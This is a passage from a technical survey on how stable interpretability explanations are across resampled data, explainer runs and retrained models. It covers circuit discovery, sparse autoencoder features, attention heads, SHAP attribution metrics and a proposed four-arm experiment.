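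They then drew four samples of 1,000 texts for each of three tasks and searched for circuits in four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and their faithfulness was comparable. Improving the explanation method therefore raised stability in some cases without a matching rise in the faithfulness score, possibly because many of the connections near the cut-off matter about equally, so swapping them changes the overlap but hardly affects the model's output.

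#### Circuits that differ because the texts do

CEAP cannot remove differences that come from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that the circuits for individual verb-agreement sentences fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found mean overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task.

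Overlap alone does not reveal how much such differences matter. In one example from that study, the circuits for two variants of a task had an overlap of 0.46. On the second variant, the first circuit reached a faithfulness of 39%, compared with 93% for the variant's own circuit. In the opposite direction the loss was small, from 108% to 96%. (Faithfulness can exceed 100% if the circuit responds more strongly than the full model.)

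Different circuits often work equally well when only the sample of texts used to find them changes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits from the Pythia family of language models were about as accurate on another sample's texts as on their own, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.02. A core of connections shared by several circuits closed more than 99% of the performance gap in every model. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits made of SAE features to reduce toxic or sycophantic output from the model Gemma-2-2B. Circuits found from two samples of texts overlapped by 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, but had nearly the same effect on the model's behaviour.

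Some circuits are much more stable than those of Méloux and colleagues. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things, using three seeds and different subsets of the data. The resulting circuits had overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0, and the same faithfulness at each circuit size.

### New runs of the explainer, same model

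Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, designed a procedure that keeps only the parts of a circuit that survive changes to the examples. It deletes each example with probability p, finds a circuit from the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A part enters the final circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and the procedure leaves out parts with a less decisive vote. With 99.9% confidence, the decision to include or exclude a part then stays the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

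$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

The image classifier experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which guarantees stability against a single change. For one task with GPT-2 small, p = 0.99 and τ = 0.90 guaranteed stability against 50 changes, but that task had only 100 training prompts, so each run used one prompt on average.

Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with 40 seeds on 100 classes of photographs, changing only the random deletions and keeping the network and photographs the same. The resulting circuits had a mean overlap of 0.973. A vote over 1,000 runs varies little. For a part that appears in 95% of runs, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so only parts very close to the threshold can enter or leave the circuit. The basic method, which ranks parts by their average relevance, has no random step and should score 1 on this test. With an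 overlap of 0.973, the procedure therefore adds little explainer noise of its own. They ran this test only on image classifiers, and their GPT-2 experiments measured accuracy and size.

It is less clear that the certified circuits are faithful. On ordinary photographs, they named the correct class 95% of the time and the full network 78%, so the two must disagree on at least 17% of images. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered with that class would have scored 100%.

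#### The same score from different parts

A faithfulness score can also be stable when nobody knows whether the selected parts are stable. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns an importance score for each part of a fixed language model. At each training step, the method picks a random number k and lets roughly the k highest-scoring parts respond to the text, while the others take values from a different text. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer.

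They trained the scores with three seeds on 12 combinations of task and model. Their main measure, the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows, averaged 2.03, with a standard deviation between seeds of only 0.038. But for one set of science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation was 0.426 around a mean of 2.50. The seed test compares only faithfulness scores, and two runs could reach the same score with circuits made of different parts.

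Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same task but share few connections. The task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave the ball to" with the right name, here "Anna". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits gave the right name every time, even with all other connections set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections.

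The penalty pushed the second circuit away from the first, so the 4.1% figure does not estimate how much ordinary reruns differ. Without the first circuit, the model was right only 46% of the time, although 93% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. This may be because the few shared connections matter disproportionately, or because the leftover connections interfered.

Méloux and colleagues found a similar pattern without any penalty when they changed the explainer's settings. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must name a later year than the one in the text, six of seven settings gave circuits that differed from the full model on 19% or 20% of outputs, but two of these circuits, with 10 and 28 connections, shared only three connections.

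### Training sparse autoencoders again

The features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns can also change when it is retrained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same language model and changed only the SAE's random seed. For an SAE with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation depended more on the seed than an older design that penalizes total feature activity, even at the same sparsity.

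Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, found much better agreement with a very small SAE. They wanted to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into a few types, so they used 15 features and averaged the activations over each sentence. They trained the SAE with five seeds, paired the features of every two runs, and counted a pair as matched if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.7. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched.

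Besides differing in size, the two SAEs come from different models, and one works with whole sentences. But Venhoff and colleagues note that Paulo and Belrose also saw more agreement with smaller models and smaller SAEs. Although the smaller SAE is more stable, its 15 features can't describe a model's activations in as much detail as 131,000 can.

A low matching rate can also exaggerate the difference between two SAEs. Suppose three features in one run point along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in another run point along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No pair has a cosine above 0.67, so none would count as matched, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

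In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features of real SAEs that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text, but they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did recur. Much of what an SAE needs to be faithful can therefore be stable even when most of its features are not.

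### Retraining the language model

Few studies retrain the language model, partly because of the cost. *Pythia* (2023) trained each model once because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Performance, internal representations and the course of training were largely stable across these runs, but the tests did not compare circuits or attributions.

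In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues compared copies of the same model by their attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens and make up many circuits. They trained 50 copies of each smaller design, which had two to eight layers, and five copies of each version of GPT-2 small. For every head in one copy, they found the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern, measured by cosine similarity. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The unstable heads matter because in deeper layers they tended to influence the output more than their stable neighbours.

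These similarities need a baseline. In a text of five tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly over everything so far and a head that attends only to the previous token have a cosine similarity of 0.68, although they do quite different things. With 50 tokens, their similarity is 0.30. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as texts grew from five to 50 tokens, and some of that fall may be due to how similarity is measured.

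They also found that weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small during training, made the heads considerably more stable. They did not test whether this change to the model made circuits more faithful.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked one simple type of attention head, which attends to the previous token, across seeds of four Pythia model sizes. In larger models, these heads appeared earlier in training and attended to the previous token more strongly. Heads with the same attention pattern may have different functions, so this is not yet evidence that circuits match across seeds.

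*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) provides a more direct test in a very small model. Its three-layer transformer could solve a task with any of three circuits, and the initial weights determined which one it learned. The paper identified the circuit learned from each of several thousand seeds by rebuilding the trained model with one circuit at a time and choosing the version that predicted best. Faithful explanations of these models *should* differ between seeds, as they should for the Celsius and Fahrenheit models. But training could change only seven quantities, all tied to the named circuits, so the experiment can't show how often full-sized models diverge in this way.

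Attention heads and SAE features are harder to compare between full-sized models than word attributions are. The word "yarn" is the same input for every model, but the third head in one model has no natural counterpart in another, and neither does a given SAE feature. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studied a toy transformer and a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, reports that features from two training runs match only after one model's internal coordinates are rotated. Without that rotation, two models that had learned the same features would seem to have learned different ones.

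Studies with a fixed language model help to interpret future comparisons of retrained ones. If resampling the texts alone reduces the overlap between circuits to 0.56, a similar overlap between two retrained models would not be evidence that the models work differently. None of the retraining studies measures both the faithfulness and the overlap of circuits in full-sized models, so it has not been tested whether a more faithful method of finding circuits would also find circuits that are more stable under retraining. The ten seeds of PolyPythias would allow such a test without new training runs.

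## How to measure stability when models are retrained

A test of whether more faithful explanations are also more stable depends on measuring stability well. Many published stability figures mix the effect of the seed with the effects of a new data split, different settings or random sampling in the explainer. A careful measurement removes these other effects one at a time, or at least shows how large they are.

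### Changing only the seed

Every run should use the same split into training and test data and the same inputs to be explained. A new split changes the data the model learns from and the inputs the attributions describe, and either change can be mistaken for an effect of the seed.

If the split changed between runs, overlaps between the test sets can still show how much of the disagreement comes from the models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* does this for 20 models that predict from gene activity whether a tumour resists radiation, each trained on a different sample of 915 tumours. The top-50 gene lists of two models for the same 40 patients had an average Jaccard value of only 0.11, compared with 0.89 for the lists of a single model for two separate groups of 40 patients. Almost all the disagreement therefore came from the models, although they differed in their training data as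 well as their seeds.

The model's settings also need to stay fixed. If each run tunes its own learning rate or regularization, the comparison mixes the effect of the seed with the effect of the settings.

Measured stability also depends on what the seed controls. Ley and colleagues varied only their networks' initial weights, so their results isolate the effect of initialization. A lender that also reshuffles its data when it retrains may see more variation. With boosted trees that use every row and column, the seed may have no effect, and comparing the runs' predicted probabilities will show whether it does.

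The next step is to check that the runs are about equally accurate, using a tolerance chosen in advance. Otherwise, a few runs that trained badly can cause much of the disagreement. In the freight study by Balfaqih and Arief, the smallest network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for every other model. But a lender that deploys whatever its next training run produces needs to know the stability across all runs, so researchers should report the result with and without the runs that fall outside the tolerance.

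Attributions usually explain the predicted label, so Zafar and colleagues compared two models only on texts that both labelled alike. With ten models, it is safer to compare every pair on the inputs that all ten label alike, because if each pair had its own set, pairs that agree on fewer labels would tend to be compared on easier inputs. The report should also state how many inputs this leaves out. If each model independently departed from the usual label on 3% of inputs, all ten would agree on about 74% of inputs (0.97¹⁰). A comparison of training methods should use the same inputs for every method, because a method whose models agree more often would otherwise keep more of the hard cases.

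### Separating training seeds from explainer seeds

Hwang and colleagues write an attribution as φ(x; s_m, s_e), where s_m is the model's training seed and s_e is the explainer's seed. To measure both sources of variation, researchers can explain every model at least twice, with a different explainer seed each time. Let D_same be the average squared distance between two attributions of the same model, and D_diff the average between attributions of different models. If the explainer's noise is independent from one attribution to the next, the part of D_diff that remains after removing that noise is

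$$D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}$$

For example, if D_diff is 0.010 and D_same is 0.006, explainer noise accounts for 60% of the squared distance between retrained models. The remaining 40% includes any repeatable explainer error that differs between models.

The explainer seeds must also differ between models, or similar sampling errors will partly cancel. The subtraction works for squared distance but not for rankings. For rankings, researchers can report the agreement within models and between models side by side.

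### SHAP explanations on small and large datasets

Hwang and colleagues used this distinction to test which source of variation matters more. They studied decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, an ordinary neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. In one comparison, they changed the training seed and kept the explainer's setting fixed. In the other, they kept the trained model and drew a new sample of 100 background rows for SHAP. Each comparison used five runs, giving ten pairs of attributions for each test input.

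| Dataset | Rows | Features | Usually the larger source of disagreement | Top three features changed between explainer runs (FT-Transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Retraining | 30% |
| German credit | 988 | 16 | Retraining | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | Explainer sampling | 49% |
| Income in Virginia | 45,960 | 8 | Explainer sampling | 24% |

Retraining generally mattered more on the two small datasets, though not for every model, and explainer sampling mattered more on the two large ones. One likely reason is that the seed changes the model less when the dataset is large, while a sample of 100 background rows is no more precise for a large dataset than for a small one. But four datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

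The model seed controlled model selection as well as training, so some of its effect may come from the models having different settings. On the German credit data, SHAP used only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible subsets of features, and the explainer seed did not control which ones. Some of the disagreement after retraining may therefore be explainer noise. This problem does not affect the other three datasets, where SHAP could use every subset.

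Using more background rows can reduce explainer noise. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows, but in only 19% with 1,600. Ley and colleagues avoided the problem by running their version of SHAP until its values settled.

Replacing the random rows with the centres of 100 clusters also made attributions much more repeatable. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the cluster-based attributions were three to eight times further than the random-row attributions from those computed with all the training rows. Clustering changes the background that SHAP compares each applicant with, so the repeatable attributions may measure a different quantity.

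#### Random reference models

To judge whether a disagreement is large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with what random models of attributions would produce. Their reference for distances divides a fixed total T at random among d features, using a Dirichlet distribution. If the r leading features receive a share w of the total on average, the expected squared distance between two random attributions is

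$$\frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\left(1-\frac{w^2}{r}-\frac{(1-w)^2}{d-r}\right)$$

where a larger κ makes the random attributions more alike. They set T to 0.4, varied w from 0.6 to 0.8 and κ from 5 to 15, and counted a distance as large if it exceeded the lowest resulting value.

For rankings, they used the Mallows model, in which random rankings scatter around a common order. Each pair of features ordered differently from the common order multiplies a ranking's probability by a factor q, which they varied from 0.3 to 0.5.

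With 100 background rows, almost no distances exceeded their reference, although the top three features often changed. The choice of references partly explains this contrast. For Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives a reference of about 0.125, but attributions based on random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 from those based on all the training rows. A distance would therefore have to be roughly ten times its usual size to exceed the reference.

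The threshold for rankings is much stricter. The top-three Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard value) can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. On the German credit data, the threshold was 0.298, so replacing just one of the three features exceeded it.

Counting how often the leading feature changes measures stability without a reference model. For FT-Transformer with randomly chosen background rows, the leading feature differed in 4.4% of comparisons on the German credit data, 5.9% on the diabetes data and 42.9% on Give Me Some Credit. On Give Me Some Credit, a rejected applicant could often be given a different main reason even though the model had not changed.

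### Four measures on one pair of attributions

A small example shows how attributions can be close in distance and still have different leading features. Suppose two training runs give a rejected applicant these scores:

| Feature | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Savings | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Debt | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Loan amount | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Age | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Time in job | +0.01 | +0.02 |

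The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between the scores, which is 0.0036. Ranked by absolute score, the top three features are income, savings and debt in run A, and debt, income and loan amount in run B. Two features are in both lists and four are in at least one, so the top-three Jaccard value is 0.50.

Rank-biased overlap compares the lists at every length and gives more weight to the top. If A_ℓ is the share of features that the top ℓ of both lists have in common, then

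$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\,\ell-1}A_\ell+p^{\,d}$$

where a smaller p puts more weight on the top of the list. Hwang and colleagues set p to 1 − 1/d, which is 5/6 here. The shares for the six lengths are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 4/5 and 1, so rank-biased overlap is 0.71.

Sign agreement, one of the measures Ley and colleagues used, is the share of the top k features that appear in both lists with the same sign. Here, income and debt do, so sign agreement for the top three is 2/3. To interpret these values, we can compare them with the average we get by shuffling run B's scores among the six features.

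| Measure | Runs A and B | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance (lower is better) | 0.0036 | 0.0357 |
| Same leading feature | 0 | 0.17 |
| Top-three Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Sign agreement, top three | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The main reason for the rejection changed from income to debt, even though the squared distance between the runs is only a tenth of what shuffling would produce. The four largest scores in each run are so close together that small changes can reorder them.

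Rank-biased overlap is barely above its chance value, though it looks high. With this choice of p, even two lists in exactly opposite orders would score 0.51, so a value of 0.7 does not mean 70% agreement.

Ley and colleagues also used two all-or-nothing measures. Signed-set agreement is 1 only if both lists contain the same top features with the same signs, so it is 0 for this pair. Consistent direction is 1 only if the top features of each run keep their signs in the other. It is 1 for the top three features but 0 when all six are included, because age changes from counting in the applicant's favour to counting against.

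The choice among these measures makes a large difference. For single networks trained on credit card default data, Ley and colleagues found an average sign agreement of 0.82 for the top five features under SHAP. Signed-set agreement was 0.29, and consistent direction over all 90 features was 0.00. Balfaqih and Arief found that the order of their models reversed when they compared the top five features instead of the whole ranking. Researchers should therefore choose their main measure before they see the results. If applicants receive three reasons, a signed comparison of the top three is more relevant than a correlation over 90 features.

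### Correcting for chance and for untrained models

If b is the value expected by chance, a similarity score s can be rescaled so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

For runs A and B, the top-three Jaccard value falls from 0.50 to 0.21, and rank-biased overlap falls from 0.71 to 0.13. Shuffling gives the right b for lists of different lengths and inputs with different numbers of features, so it makes results from short and long texts easier to compare.

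When the models share an encoder, chance is still too low a baseline. The same formula works with the untrained-model baseline as b. This can change the ranking of explainers, as it did for the four that Zafar and colleagues compared.

The untrained model would be a cleaner baseline if it had the encoder's original pretrained weights as well as a random classification head. A random head can predict the opposite label, so it is also better to explain the same class in both models and to average over several random heads. The raw score should appear next to the corrected one, because an applicant cares how much of the explanation will change.

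### Why pairs of runs are not independent

Four runs give six pairs, but those pairs do not amount to six separate experiments, because each run takes part in three of them. Let σ be the standard deviation of the agreement scores and c the correlation between the scores of two pairs that share a run. With n runs, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n(n-1)/2}\,\bigl[1+2(n-2)\,c\bigr]$$

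The correlation c lies between 0 and 0.5. When c is 0.5, the six pairs from four runs give only as much information as two independent pairs, and the pairs from n runs give as much as n/2 independent pairs.

The 20 runs in the freight study give 190 pairs. For the smallest network, the top-five Jaccard values had a standard deviation of 0.19. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.19/√190, or 0.014. If c is 0.25, the true standard error is 0.044, and if c is 0.5, it is 0.060.

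Resampling runs instead of pairs takes this dependence into account. From four runs, a researcher might draw runs 1, 1, 3 and 4, with replacement, and average the agreement over the pairs among them. The researcher must leave out the pair that matches run 1 with itself, because a run always agrees perfectly with itself. After several thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the averages gives a confidence interval.

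With four runs this interval is very rough, because only 35 combinations are possible and four of those repeat a single run, which leaves no pair of different runs to compare. Ten runs allow 92,378 combinations. Adding test inputs does not make up for having few runs, because more applicants provide no information about what another training run would have produced.

### What an average can hide

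An average attribution can hide groups of models that rely on different features. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* illustrates this with 10,000 logistic regressions that use the activity of 1,000 genes to tell tumours from normal tissue. There is one model for each combination of 100 data splits and 100 strengths of regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small.

Strongly and weakly regularized models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but relied on different genes. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes for strongly regularized models in 73 of the 100 splits and for weakly regularized models in none. The study then simulated 50 researchers who each averaged the attributions of 100 models, trained with ten regularization strengths on each of ten splits. HMGCS2 was missing from all 50 averaged lists.

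In 43 cases, the averaged list combined the genes typical of both kinds of model more fully than any of the 100 models used to compute it. A biologist could therefore report a combination of genes that no fitted model had relied on to the same extent. However, the attributions changed gradually with regularization strength, so the two kinds of model are the ends of a range, not separate clusters. Regularization strength is a setting, so this variation is another reason to keep settings fixed when testing seeds.

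#### Reversed signs in a few runs

For each of 100 splits, the same study includes 100 neural networks that differed only in their seeds. The average cosine similarity between two networks' SHAP attributions was high, at 0.857, but 95 of the 100 splits contained at least one pair whose attributions pointed in opposite directions. The most extreme pair had a cosine of −0.958. In 79 splits, two to seven networks formed a group separate from the rest.

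An average similarity cannot reveal such a group. If 97 networks have cosines of 0.97 with each other and three point the opposite way, 291 of the 4,950 pairs are negative, but the average is still about 0.86, the same as if every pair had a cosine of 0.86. Reporting the lowest similarity and the number of negative pairs distinguishes the two cases.

The signs may have reversed because SHAP explained the raw score for only one class, not because the networks used the evidence in opposite ways. Each network computes one raw score for "tumour" and another for "normal", and its prediction depends only on the difference between them. If training adds the same function of the input to both scores, the attribution for each score changes but the prediction does not. LIME explained the predicted probability instead, and its explanations formed a single group in all 100 splits. Researchers who compare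 retrained classifiers should therefore explain the probability or the difference between the scores.

#### Reporting the whole distribution

Hwang and colleagues reported all five explainer runs for the rejected German credit applicant whose two SHAP runs had no top-three feature in common. No feature was in the top three in more than three runs, and the number of existing credit lines ranged in rank from second to eleventh. This applicant is an extreme case, because for the median applicant three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs. A table of each feature's median score, range of ranks and frequency in the top three would show readers how stable an explanation is.

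Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, developed a way to turn such a distribution into a ranking. They repeatedly resample the training data, refit the model and compute SHAP values for the rows left out. For each refit, they add up the absolute SHAP values of a feature. The feature's score is then

$$\text{RoSHAP}=(1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where P₀ is the share of refits in which the feature has no importance, m is its median importance in the others, and s is the standard deviation of its importance over all refits. Suppose two features are used in every refit and have a median importance of 10. If their standard deviations are 2 and 5, they score 50 and 20.

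In a simulation with 1,000 features, only ten of which mattered, a single run gave no importance to the strongest of the ten. RoSHAP ranked it first with 1,000 refits and second with ten. With either number of refits, RoSHAP's top 12 included eight of the ten useful features, while the single run's top 12 included four.

Xiang and colleagues resampled the data and initialized their models with a fixed seed, so these results do not measure retraining stability. They leave randomness in the model to future work. Researchers could compute the same summary for models that differ only in their seeds, but it uses absolute values, so it would not show when a feature's score changes sign between runs. A plot of the signed scores would show these changes.

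### An experiment with four training arms

These measurements could test the claim by Li and colleagues that making explanations more faithful can also make them more stable. REGEX combines robustness training with explanation-guided training (the attention loss), so a test needs to separate their effects by comparing four arms: ordinary training, robustness training only, explanation-guided training only, and both together.

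All four arms would use the same ten or more seeds, so that each seed sets the same initial weights and data order in every arm. Resampling whole seeds, keeping each seed's four models together, would then give a confidence interval for the difference between any two arms. With four seeds, the standard error of REGEX's stability gain with BERT was about 0.07. If it shrinks with the square root of the number of seeds, it would be about 0.044 with ten and 0.031 with 20. Ten seeds should be enough to detect a gain of 0.13 like the one Li and colleagues found, but 20 would be safer if each component contributes only half of that gain.

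Researchers would explain every model with scaled attention and integrated gradients, both of which the attention loss directly involves. They would also use SHAP and LIME as a more independent check.

Every run would get a faithfulness score and a stability score. The faithfulness score would be the run's deletion score minus that of a random ranking on the same model, because training can change how a model responds to *any* deleted words. The stability score would be the run's average agreement with the other runs in its arm, corrected for the untrained-model baseline. Two further measurements would help explain the results: how sharply each model's output changes after small changes to the input, and how closely the runs' predictions agree on partly masked texts.

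| Result compared with ordinary training | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Explanation-guided training alone raises faithfulness and stability for all explainers, while sensitivity to small input changes stays the same | A causal link |
| Robustness training alone raises both, while explanation-guided training raises only faithfulness | Smoothness as a common cause |
| Explanation-guided training raises stability only for scaled attention and integrated gradients | An effect of the training target on those explainers |
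| Only the combination raises both | An interaction between the two kinds of training, with the cause still unclear |

The experiment could fail to test the causal claim if explanation-guided training does not raise faithfulness on its own, as happened for most scores in Li and colleagues' ablation. A pilot study should therefore find a dataset and a loss weight for which the training does raise faithfulness. Researchers could then try several weights. If the causal claim is true, stability should rise with faithfulness, and within each arm, runs with more faithful attributions should also tend to be more stable. With ten runs, however, a correlation within one arm would have to exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance, so this evidence would be weaker than the comparison between arms.

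Even the result in the first row would not rule out another common cause, because explanation-guided training might make both the models more alike and their attributions more faithful. Closer agreement between the models on masked texts would support this explanation. A control could train attention to match a fixed pattern unrelated to the model's reasoning, such as one based on word position. If that raised stability as much as matching integrated gradients did, a shared target would be enough to explain the gain in stability.

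Researchers could also use the same 40 models to test whether more faithful explanations are more stable. They could explain each model with a small and a large number of SHAP samples, check that the larger number gives more faithful attributions, and compare stability between seeds. Because the models would be identical in both conditions, any gain in stability would have to come from the better explanations.
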